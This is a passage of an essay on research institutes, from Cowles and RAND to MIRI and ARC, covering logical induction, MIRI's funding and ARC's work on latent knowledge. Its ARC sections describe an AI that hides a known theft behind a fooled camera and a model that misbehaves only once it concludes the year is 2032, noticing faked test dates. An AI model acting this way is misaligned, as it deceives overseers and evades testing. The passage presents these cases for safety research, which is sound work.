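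They also explain RAND's decline. Success made people confident, so they repeated what had worked, and it also made RAND bigger. Lee reports that the staff grew from 225 in 1948 to 1,100 in 1962, and the annual budget from $3.5 million to more than $20 million. People could no longer know everyone, so they kept to their own groups, and the rebels left as the committees multiplied. The budget per employee, after inflation, was about the same in 1962 as in 1948, so if RAND had become less inventive, a lack of spare money was probably not the reason.

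An organization that welcomes odd people should have many failures and a few great successes, as RAND did. Luck then matters a good deal. If each unusual researcher has a one in fifty chance of producing a lasting theory, an institute with ten of them has an 18 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰). But this kind of luck can't explain Cowles, which produced at least three lasting theories. At the same odds, ten people would do that less than once in a thousand tries. Either the odds were much better at Cowles or one success made the next more likely.

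The evidence for mixing disciplines is weaker. Arrow's theorem began with a question from a philosopher, but Bellman, Shapley and Nash were mathematicians who mostly proved their results alone or with other mathematicians. Centres set up to mix disciplines also often disappoint. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) cites a study of six such centres at universities, which found that most were loose collections of individuals, even though they had enough money and their researchers wanted to collaborate.

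The Macy Foundation, a medical charity in New York, ran a famous experiment of this kind. It paid for ten meetings between 1946 and 1953 on feedback in machines, animals and societies. The regular members included von Neumann, Savage, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, and it would be hard to assemble a more gifted or more varied group. They spread the ideas of feedback and information, under the name of cybernetics, to psychology, biology and even family therapy. But the meetings produced no body of theorems like those from Cowles or RAND. The members talked for a couple of days, once or twice a year, and then went home to other jobs. (The foundation mainly wanted the disciplines to talk to each other, so by its own standard the meetings may have been a success.)

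The Rockefeller Foundation funded the Dartmouth summer project of 1956. Its organizers thought that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and they hoped for a breakthrough within two months. According to Hounshell, they got a name for the field, artificial intelligence, and a strong sense of rivalry. Newell and Simon had already written their theorem-proving program at RAND.

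### A client with hard problems

Soldiers and planners also brought mathematicians good questions. Bunk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* traces RAND's origins to a wartime problem with the B-29 bomber, which was inefficient over long distances in the Pacific. Civilian scientists proposed removing its armour. The lighter bombers flew too fast for Japanese fighters and more of them came back, although Air Force doctrine had held that fighters would destroy an unprotected plane.

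Practical questions have led to deep mathematics too. In 1943 a Navy captain complained to the Statistical Research Group, a wartime office at Columbia University, that ammunition tests were wasteful because an experienced officer could often see after a few rounds that firing the rest was pointless. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman thought about the problem and took it to Abraham Wald, who within days had the main idea of sequential analysis, the theory of when to stop collecting data. Wald had little freedom in choosing this problem, and the group closed when the war ended.

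Practical problems also led to new theory in the Soviet Union. Leonid Kantorovich came to linear programming in the late 1930s because a plywood company asked how to divide its logs among its machines. In 1955 air force officers asked Lev Pontryagin's group in Moscow how to steer an aircraft through a manoeuvre in the shortest time, and the group answered with a general theory of optimal control that overlaps with Bellman's.

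However, Cowles in its best years had no client of this kind. Haavelmo was trying to repair the logic of his own subject, and Arrow and Debreu were working on a question from the 1870s. A client's problem can also be too hard. The captain's problem led to a theory because everyone knew what a wasted round was, but RAND's analysts were stuck for years on the specification problem. Wallsten therefore gives early RAND too much credit in arguing that its researchers stayed on course because they shared the aim of minimizing the chance of a catastrophic war.

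### The supply of mathematicians

The simplest explanation is that many very good mathematicians needed work. The war had taught some of them to enjoy practical problems, and Hitler had driven others out of Europe. The best available comparison, Cowles before and after 1943, fits this explanation because the results came once Marschak had hired such people. RAND likewise started with veterans of the government's wartime mathematics panel.

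Economists have measured the effect of refugees in other fields. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger found in 2014 that American patents rose by 31 percent in the areas of chemistry where émigrés from Nazi Germany worked, mostly because the émigrés attracted new people to their subjects. But George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in 2012 that when Soviet mathematicians came to the United States after 1991, American mathematicians in the same fields published less. Universities had a limited number of jobs, and the immigrants took some of them. Talent seems to add most where somebody also creates new jobs, as Cowles and RAND did.

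These people also did well at ordinary universities. Wald built a general theory of statistical decisions at Columbia while Marschak was trying to hire him, and Nash and Shapley were graduate students at Princeton when they did their best-known work. This supports the view that the people mattered most, but it also makes the institutes look less necessary.

### Results that were about to arrive

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that most discoveries occur to several people independently. If Merton was right, historians who credit an institute with a theorem may only be recording who finished first.

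Much of the work from Cowles and RAND was also done elsewhere, at about the same time or earlier. Kantorovich worked out linear programming eight years before Dantzig, and McKenzie proved that market-clearing prices exist at about the same time as Arrow and Debreu. In 1926, long before Savage, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices. Game theory, linear programming and Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling, all began outside RAND, although Bunk says that RAND's scholars developed the basics of all three. Monte Carlo methods began at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

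Arrow's impossibility theorem fits less well. Condorcet had described voting cycles more than 160 years earlier, but nobody since had proved a general result. Black was looking for conditions under which voting works, and there is no sign that anyone else was close to the theorem.

The institutes made more difference to the uptake of discoveries than to the discoveries themselves. Hardly anybody read Kantorovich's 1939 booklet, even in the Soviet Union, where economists had political reasons to avoid a theory of prices. Dantzig's method was the subject of a conference within two years and was used in industry within five. Ramsey died at 26, and few economists noticed his paper until Savage's book appeared. Herbert Simon, quoted by Hounshell, remembered Cowles and RAND as "the places to see and to be seen". If uptake is one test of a lasting theory, the institutes made a real contribution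 by being such places.

### Military money

Some historians think military funding changed what researchers found worth knowing. Paul Forman argued this about the physics of electronics in 1985, and Stuart Leslie extended the argument to the science departments of MIT and Stanford. Philip Mirowski applied it to economics in *Machine Dreams* (2002). As Coyne and Bills summarize the book, economists who worked alongside military analysts came to model people as automatons and markets as a kind of computer. Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger replied to Leslie that nobody had shown what path science would have taken otherwise, and that the money might simply have paid for more of what scientists already wanted to do.

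If patrons decided which theories won, the theories they liked should have prospered and the others faded. Linear programming and Soviet studies fit, since the Air Force wanted both. Hounshell adds a subtler case. RAND's economists had been studying how engineers develop new weapons, but two famous papers that came out of the project, by Richard Nelson and Arrow, owed more to the alarm over Sputnik than to those studies. Nelson and Arrow argued that private firms spend too little on basic research because they cannot keep all the benefits, so the government should spend more. This was a convenient conclusion for an institute that lived on government research money. (It may still be correct.)

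Military money seems to have affected which subjects got the most attention in the 1950s much more than which ideas survived. RAND issued Arrow's impossibility theorem although the theorem cast doubt on treating the Soviet Union as a single player. Game theory disappointed the Air Force and did best decades later among economists. Paul Erickson's 2015 history, *The World the Game Theorists Made*, describes how military funding kept game theorists at work in the 1950s, but also how psychologists, peace researchers and biologists each took what they needed from the theory. In 1973, for example, John Maynard Smith and George Price used it to explain why animals seldom fight to the death.

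Coyne and Bills ask what RAND's people would have achieved elsewhere. The universities provide a rough answer. Some of the work mathematicians did at universities in those years, like Wald's at Columbia, was as good as RAND's, but the Navy was paying for much of that too.

### Six cases side by side

| | Free to choose problems | Client with a practical question | Strong mathematicians | Lasting theory |
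|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowles in Colorado, 1932–39 | Yes | No | Few | Little |
| Cowles in Chicago, 1943–48 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| RAND's mathematics department | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RAND's bombing study | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wartime group at Columbia | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Macy meetings | Yes | No | Some | Little |

Neither freedom nor a client was always necessary, and neither was enough. All three groups that produced lasting theory had strong mathematicians, but so did the bombing study and, to a lesser extent, the Macy meetings. Those two lacked a question precise enough for a mathematician to know when it had been answered. Cowles had such a question in Chicago because Haavelmo had already stated the problem of estimating several relations at once. Six cases picked with hindsight cannot prove that this explains the difference, and it is easier to judge afterwards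 whether a question was precise enough.

### A RAND for AI

Wallsten wants to apply RAND's example to the governance of AI, meaning the rules and agreements under which companies and countries develop it. Governance is a different subject from alignment, but the institute Wallsten proposes would face some of the same problems. Nuclear strategists needed words such as "deterrence" and "second strike" before governments could negotiate sensibly. Wallsten thinks AI policy has no such vocabulary, and counts at least four meanings of "AI safety" alone. The institute would have about fourteen resident scholars and spend $12 million a year from an endowment of $250 million. AI companies could provide most of the money, but donors would get no seats on the board and could never take their money back.

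The closest model for its structure is the Santa Fe Institute, which Los Alamos scientists founded in 1984 to study complex systems. It has kept a small resident staff and a large network of visitors for four decades. Wallsten also admits that RAND owed its success more to its people and the leaders who chose them than to its structure, and that its analysts made terrible mistakes over Vietnam by assuming that people would behave rationally.

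The nuclear strategists needed secret data. Augenstein could make the case for missiles in 1954 because he knew how light a hydrogen bomb would be. This casts doubt on Wallsten's argument that the scholars would not need access to the companies' models, since the strategists did not need enriched uranium. Wallsten's claim that nuclear strategy came primarily from one institute is also doubtful, because Bernard Brodie set out the basic idea of deterrence at Yale in 1945, before RAND existed, and Schelling did much of his thinking at universities.

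Under the proposal's test of success, the founders should redesign or close the institute if its research has not informed any decision by a government or company after five years. RAND's study of overseas bases would have passed this test, but game theory would have failed it, because more than forty years separated Nash's proof from the radio spectrum auctions. A funder who wants theory of that kind needs some other way to distinguish slow progress from a lack of progress.

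### The missile gap

RAND's sense of urgency, which Augier, March and Marshall count among its strengths, also did harm. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Daniel Ellsberg describes working seventy hours a week during his first summer at RAND in 1958. He and another young economist did not join its generous pension plan because neither expected to live to collect. American intelligence was predicting that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. RAND's research and some of its researchers helped John F. Kennedy campaign on this "missile gap" in 1960.

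By Ellsberg's account, the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles in 1961, and the United States had about forty. The official estimate that September was 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, still a small fraction of the forecast. Ellsberg wrote that he and his colleagues had been "working conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem". Their work added to the pressure for a rapid American build-up, which gave the Soviets a reason to build more missiles of their own. The supposed missile gap was not the only cause of the build-up, since RAND had recommended intercontinental missiles in 1954, before anybody spoke of a gap. Schelling and others from the same circle later wrote some of the first serious books on arms control.

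An AI company or a government could make the same mistake by rushing because it believes a rival is about to overtake it. Secrecy makes this mistake harder to correct. The Army and Navy had doubted the high forecasts, but RAND's analysts worked for the Air Force, and most had no clearance for the satellite photographs that settled the question. RAND was better placed to judge the Soviet economy, because its economists had spent years compiling their own figures for prices and output. A former research director told Hounshell that these figures served as a check on the CIA's estimates.

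## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2000 to 2024

### From building AI to studying it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky looked into this assumption and decided it was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on how to make such a machine safe.

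The institute did little mathematics for the next ten years. It wrote for the public, helped run a conference called the Singularity Summit, and tried to build a community of people who worried about the risk. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, credits it with writing about alignment in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did.

In 2013 the institute took its present name and made mathematical research its main work. It was thirteen years old, slightly older than Cowles had been when Marschak took over. The change was partly about recruitment. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records MIRI's view that technical problems attracted abler people than questions of strategy did, and got more attention from academics. These are good reasons to do hard mathematics, but they don't help anyone choose which problem to work on.

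### The agent foundations agenda

At the end of 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's research problems in agent foundations, which seeks mathematical models of reasoning and goal-directed agents. Savage's theory provides one such model, but its decision-maker knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and stands outside the world. An AI system has limited time to think, runs on a computer inside the world it is trying to affect, and might rewrite its own program. MIRI's researchers doubted that anyone could make such a system reliable without first knowing what would count as good reasoning for it, even with unlimited computing power.

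The agenda's open problems included these:

- How confident should a reasoner be in a mathematical statement that it has had no time to prove or refute?
- How can a program work out what would happen if it chose differently, when its code allows only one choice?
- When should an AI trust a successor that is more intelligent than itself?
- How can it model a world that is bigger than the model and contains the AI?
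- How could designers build an agent that lets them correct it or switch it off, when almost any goal gives it a reason to resist?

Researchers still disagree about whether these were good problems to choose.

### The workshops

MIRI did much of its early research at workshops. MIRI (2013) describes the first, which lasted eight days in November 2012 and had four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. They found what MIRI called a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem from the 1930s. Tarski showed that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define its own truth, because one could then construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is false.

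The four replaced truth with probability. An example is the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below one half". If its probability were below one half, a reasoner who knew this would be certain of the sentence, and if it were above one half, the reasoner would reject it. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, which works as long as the reasoner knows its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as Nash's did. It shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them.

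The second workshop ran for three weeks in April 2013, and twelve people attended for some or all of it. Its main subject was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI will hand over to a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The first AI must therefore prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can already prove X. So a consistent system cannot prove in general that its own proofs, or those of a successor with the same axioms, are trustworthy.

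Some of the participants also used Löb's theorem to show that two programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's code. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and otherwise defects. Let X be the statement that both cooperate. If X is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, so X is true. Anyone can prove this implication from the code, so by Löb's theorem X is provable, and both programs cooperate. Such a program still defects against one that always defects. These programs avoid the equilibrium that troubled Flood and Dresher, but the method requires players that can read each other's code, so it would not have helped human players such as Alchian and Williams.

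MIRI had held six workshops by the end of 2013. Earlier results had been slow to appear, even as drafts, so participants in the December workshop tried writing theirs up during the event. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (Fallenstein, 2013) lists seven short papers from that week. *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (MIRI, 2013) notes that several built on earlier workshops and on work done between them. One of Fallenstein's results was an endless sequence of sound formal systems, each able to prove the next one consistent, so an AI could in principle keep handing over to slightly weaker successors forever.

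Yudkowsky described the opposite danger, that an agent might trust its successor too easily. An agent wants a button pressed at some point, but it does nothing because it can prove that its successor will make sure this happens. Each successor reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button.

Many of the same people kept returning to MIRI's workshops. MIRI listed nine participants for the seventh, in May 2014, all of whom had attended earlier ones, and only Yudkowsky was from MIRI. Soares, who attended from Google, was running the institute a year later. MIRI also encouraged local groups to hold their own workshops. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat 2015) describes a one-day meeting at which four people read papers on logical uncertainty. Sam Eisenstat was on MIRI's staff by 2017. The later events listed in MIRI's *Research Workshops* were often shorter, such as a two-day meeting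 in November 2017 and a weekend for research interns in July 2018.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result concerns the first problem on the list. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because every statement logically implies every mathematical truth. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Someone who follows the rules of probability must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it. Savage recognized this difficulty in 1967.

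*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) handles this problem with an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical sentence is a stock worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the stock's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence. New theorems come out slowly. For example, those released by day *n* might be all the theorems of arithmetic that have a proof of at most *n* characters.

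A trader is a rule for buying and selling that depends on the prices so far. It is efficient if a computer can work out its orders for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader's holdings have a value under each way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all these ways of marking sentences, its losses stay within some limit while its possible gains have no limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

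Suppose the price of a share in "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the theorem is proved on day 20. A trader who buys one share a day has risked $9.50 before then. From day 20 on, each share the trader buys for 50 cents is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's gains grow without limit and the market fails the test.

Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If shares in two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, and someone has proved that at least one of the sentences is true, then ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

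The digits of π are a harder case because nobody knows a fast way to predict distant ones. If shares in "the *n*th digit is a 7" kept selling at 5 cents, a trader could keep buying them, waiting for old bets to be settled before risking much more. Provided that no efficient method can find a pattern in the digits, about a tenth of the shares would pay out, so each would bring in 10 cents on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents as *n* grows. If a fast program could find a pattern, a trader would use it to drive the prices towards 0 and $1.

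Prices can also become accurate before proofs appear. Suppose a fast program writes out an endless list of theorems, but the proof of the *n*th appears long after day *n*. The price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* still approaches $1 as *n* grows. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these theorems too cheaply and collecting when the proofs arrived.

Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to compute such a market:

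1. List all the efficient traders and give each one a range of budgets, scaling down any trade that could lose more than the budget.
2. Combine them into one supertrader, giving them smaller and smaller weights so that they can never lose more than $2 in total.
3. On day *n*, search for prices at which the supertrader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The supertrader's total gain is then less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1. If any efficient trader could gain without limit, the supertrader would too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and loses at most $2 on its other orders. So no efficient trader can gain without limit.

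The third step works only if each trader's orders change continuously with the prices. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is worth $1 at any price below 50 cents and nothing at any other price. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise would profit at every price. If the trader's orders have to change continuously, there is a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. Arrow and Debreu had to rule out economies of scale for much the same reason.

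### What it left open

The paper lists seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method to have two of them, that a computer can carry it out and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and proved that it has versions of ten more. For instance, a logical inductor learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately and to give its future probabilities more weight than its present ones. This is a partial answer to the problem of trusting a successor. The best evidence for the method's one underlying condition is that so many properties follow from it.

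However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the prices could be absurd for the first billion days. Nobody can compute how long the price of a theorem will take to get close to $1. If they could, they could test whether any sentence is a theorem by waiting that long and looking at the price, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for arithmetic. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it can't be directed towards a question such as Goldbach's conjecture. It doesn't choose actions either, so the problem of a program that considers choosing differently remained open.

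Yuan (2016) introduced the result to other mathematicians in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. In the discussion that followed, the philosopher David Corfield pointed out that mathematicians often believe a conjecture because it resembles something they have proved, and doubted that the theory had much to offer on this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, replied that a logical inductor will learn from any analogy between two lists of statements that a fast program can write out, if the corresponding statements are usually both true or both false. Another mathematician, Mike Shulman, was not sure that many real analogies have this form. But an analogy that nobody can turn into predictions would be hard to use in any formal theory.

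MIRI compared logical induction to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which nobody can compute but which helped inspire practical methods that combine many predictors. It hoped engineers could one day relate their approximations to an ideal known to behave well. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter version, presented at a conference on rationality and knowledge. In 2019 John Wentworth, an independent researcher, argued that any logical inductor is equivalent to some market of traders. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to choices in 2023. The Alignment Research Center also drew on it in its work on estimating without proof.

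This is real uptake, but mostly among people who already worked on alignment. There is little sign yet that the work has spread to other subjects or changed anyone's practice. One could have said much the same about the military uses of game theory ten years after Nash's proof.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Before logical induction was public, Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work in unusual depth. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than it took in, and wanted to grow. It submitted five results from the previous eighteen months, four of them on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy sent the papers to eight outside academics and to its technical advisers, who included Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. One of its programme officers also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

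The reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive, except for one paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked the time to discuss the work properly. If this was right, the reviewers could not have told a good programme from a bad one. But neither MIRI nor the funder had a better test. The funder had asked for papers by newer staff, so the sample was not meant to represent MIRI's whole record. Christiano, who had thought about such problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers.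 He had also worked with MIRI, so his opinion could reflect better understanding or greater sympathy.

Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 for one year instead. It did so partly because it was unsure of its own judgment and partly to recognize MIRI's early work on alignment. The grant was still MIRI's largest up to then. MIRI (2016) planned to use it and a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson to help double its research team.

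A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) attributes the change largely to a very positive review of logical induction by one outstanding machine-learning researcher, whom it does not name. The opinions of most of its advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. One researcher's opinion of one result therefore had more effect on MIRI's funding than the whole of the previous year's review, which is a reason to be careful about treating grants as a measure of research quality.

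In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years, an amount set by a committee. In 2020 MIRI announced another $7.7 million over two years, most of it from Open Philanthropy. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave about $4.4 million. According to MIRI, it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, more than three times what it spent in 2015.

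### The secret programme

Much of this growth went into a new line of research. From 2017 MIRI hired software engineers and looked for an alternative to the usual methods of training neural networks, one that would produce AI people could understand from the start. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless someone specifically decided to release them. He thought some findings might help others build dangerous AI sooner. He also wanted researchers to follow ideas without first worrying about whether they were safe to publish.

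In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. A MIRI employee has since called the programme the right bet but said that it produced essentially nothing.

MIRI was honest to admit this, but outsiders learned very little from the failure. RAND's bombing study was also secret, but Air Force officers could read it and object. MIRI's programme had no client who could do the same. Another group with a similar idea would have trouble finding out whether MIRI's version failed because the idea was wrong, because the engineering was too hard or because time ran short.

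The agent foundations team continued to publish. In 2018 Demski and Scott Garrabrant released *Embedded Agency*, an illustrated account of the problems the team worked on, and in 2021 Garrabrant published a new mathematical approach to time and causation.

### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders now thought that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a dangerous AI. Most of its researchers had answered a poll the previous autumn, and their median estimate was that general AI was nine years away. GPT-4 had been more capable than some of them expected, and politicians and the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than they had hoped. MIRI decided to press for an international agreement to halt progress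 towards smarter-than-human AI. One colleague dissented in the announcement, arguing that MIRI was best at research and should concentrate on technical work useful to regulators.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had increasingly come to doubt that its work would yield significant results in time. The leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it run independently under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own funding, but decided on a complete separation. The decision was not due to a lack of money, as MIRI expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years.

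Readers of the announcement asked why an institute that wanted to halt AI would give up research when a halt would allow time for it. A staff member answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in the kind it was giving up. Soares and Yudkowsky also think people should find ways to make themselves more intelligent before returning to alignment. If that is the plan, present-day theory matters less even with plenty of time.

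In August, Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found a grant. The discussions that led to his team's closure had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applications took up more. He meant to stop worrying about money for a while and get back to research. Someone helping the team find a new home had at first thought the closure a serious mistake, but after talking to its members concluded that they would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than working for an institute that had lost hope in them. The members had not settled on a leader or a common programme, however, and the most likely arrangement was an umbrella organization for individual researchers.

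Demski has continued to study when an agent can trust its successors, and in 2025 he wrote an explanation of Eisenstat's new mathematical theory of how concepts form. Benson-Tilsen has since started the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic methods that would let parents have healthier and more intelligent children.

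## Alignment theory institutes from 2021 to 2026

Paul Christiano, one of the four people at MIRI's first workshop, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley in 2021. ARC started from neural networks of the kind developers train, whereas MIRI had started from ideal reasoners. Even so, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions ARC's reputation for unusually abstract work. Two newer institutes, Resolution and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, also look for general reasons to trust an AI system, but in other parts of mathematics.

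### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC began with the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. In December 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, and picks actions after which it predicts the camera will show the diamond. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The owners would see only the picture, but the AI may well know about the theft, because it has to model the thief to predict what the camera will show.

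Suppose the developers add a second network, a reporter, which reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people know the right answer. The reporter might learn to translate the information in that activity, or it might learn to predict what a person would conclude from the camera. Both kinds of reporter answer correctly in training, because people were right in those cases. They give different answers only when the camera misleads people, which is when the owners need the reporter.

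This is the CoinRun problem in a harder form. Developers can stage and correctly label only the thefts they understand. ARC's researchers would propose a training method and then try to describe a plausible network for which the method would produce the wrong reporter. They found such a network for every method.

### Heuristic arguments

Another approach is to ask why the camera shows the diamond. If the usual reason is that the diamond is there, a picture that appears for some other reason should stand out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It requires an explanation of the network's behaviour that a computer can use, but nobody expects to find a full proof about a network with billions of parameters. ARC once described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, with formal verification,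 the practice of proving things about programs.

In 2022 Christiano, Xu and Eric Neyman proposed using heuristic arguments instead of proofs. Mathematicians believed that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, long before they had any prospect of proving it. The heuristic argument is that near a large number *n*, about one number in ln *n* is prime. If the primality of *n* and of *n* + 2 were independent, about one number in (ln *n*)² would start a pair, and these chances add up to infinity. The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes one apart, which is wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A heuristic argument can therefore fail, but someone can repair it by pointing out the structure it missed.

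ARC wanted an algorithm that could take in arguments like these about any calculation, including a neural network, and improve its estimate of the result with each one. ARC was betting that when a calculation has a very surprising result, there is a reason for it, even if nobody can prove the result. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle.

### Rare failures and the matching sampling principle

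Such an algorithm might also reveal failures too rare to show up in tests. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers can change the dates on the newspapers they show it, but a capable model may notice that other details don't fit. Someone who understood how the model works could look for the part that checks the year and remove it.

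The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* works out a simple case. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. A tester would need about 10¹⁸ trials to see one, which would take 32 years at a billion trials a second. But if the tester knows about the three conditions, they can estimate the probability of each with about a million trials and multiply the results, for a total of about three million trials.

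Three million trials give only a rough estimate, since the tester would see each condition about once. Getting each probability to within about 10 percent takes about 300 million trials in all, still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸. A much larger error can come from assuming that the three conditions are independent. If some common cause sets off all three once in ten billion inputs, a few million trials will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be a hundred million times too low. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how well the tester understands the network.

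In 2025 ARC made the comparison with sampling its main standard. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some mechanistic method can do at least as well with the same amount of computation. A mechanistic method estimates a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unseen outputs resemble those already seen. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a program's average output is 0, but the program returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because the other outputs would still be estimated to average 0.

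That would be a terrible estimate if the program always returned 1. ARC's reply is that there would then be a short explanation of why it does, and the estimator should receive that explanation as advice. For any network, the principle says that there is an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own parameters, and an estimator that uses it as follows:

- It takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
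- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples achieve on average.
- It is mechanistic.

The explanation could just state the answer, so to prevent this ARC tests the estimator on randomly chosen questions about the network. Nobody would read the explanation, which might be as hard to follow as the network itself. In a more practical version of the principle, a second program monitors the network's training and has to find the explanation in about the time the training takes.

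ARC asks only that an estimator match random sampling, because some facts have no explanation beyond the calculation itself. Suppose a program answers yes or no based on the first ten bits of its input, and its answers to the 1,024 possible cases are as good as random. Sampling 512 random inputs typically gives an estimate of the share of yes answers that is off by about 2.2 percentage points. An estimator that checks 512 different cases and assumes the rest split evenly is typically off by about 1.1. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit, but the principle does not imply them.

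### Results on random networks

ARC's approach did poorly in its first experiments on language models. Hilton and Gabriel Wu took small models of one to four layers and tried to estimate how often each would pick a particular word, when the true chance was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their best method for using the models' internals was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the word and then corrects for the oversampling. ARC then went back to networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain.

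A one-neuron example shows how to find an average without sampling. Suppose the neuron computes *z* = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ and outputs *z* if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, *z* is normal with a standard deviation of 5, and the average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 2. Estimating this average to within about 1 percent by sampling would take about 21,000 draws.

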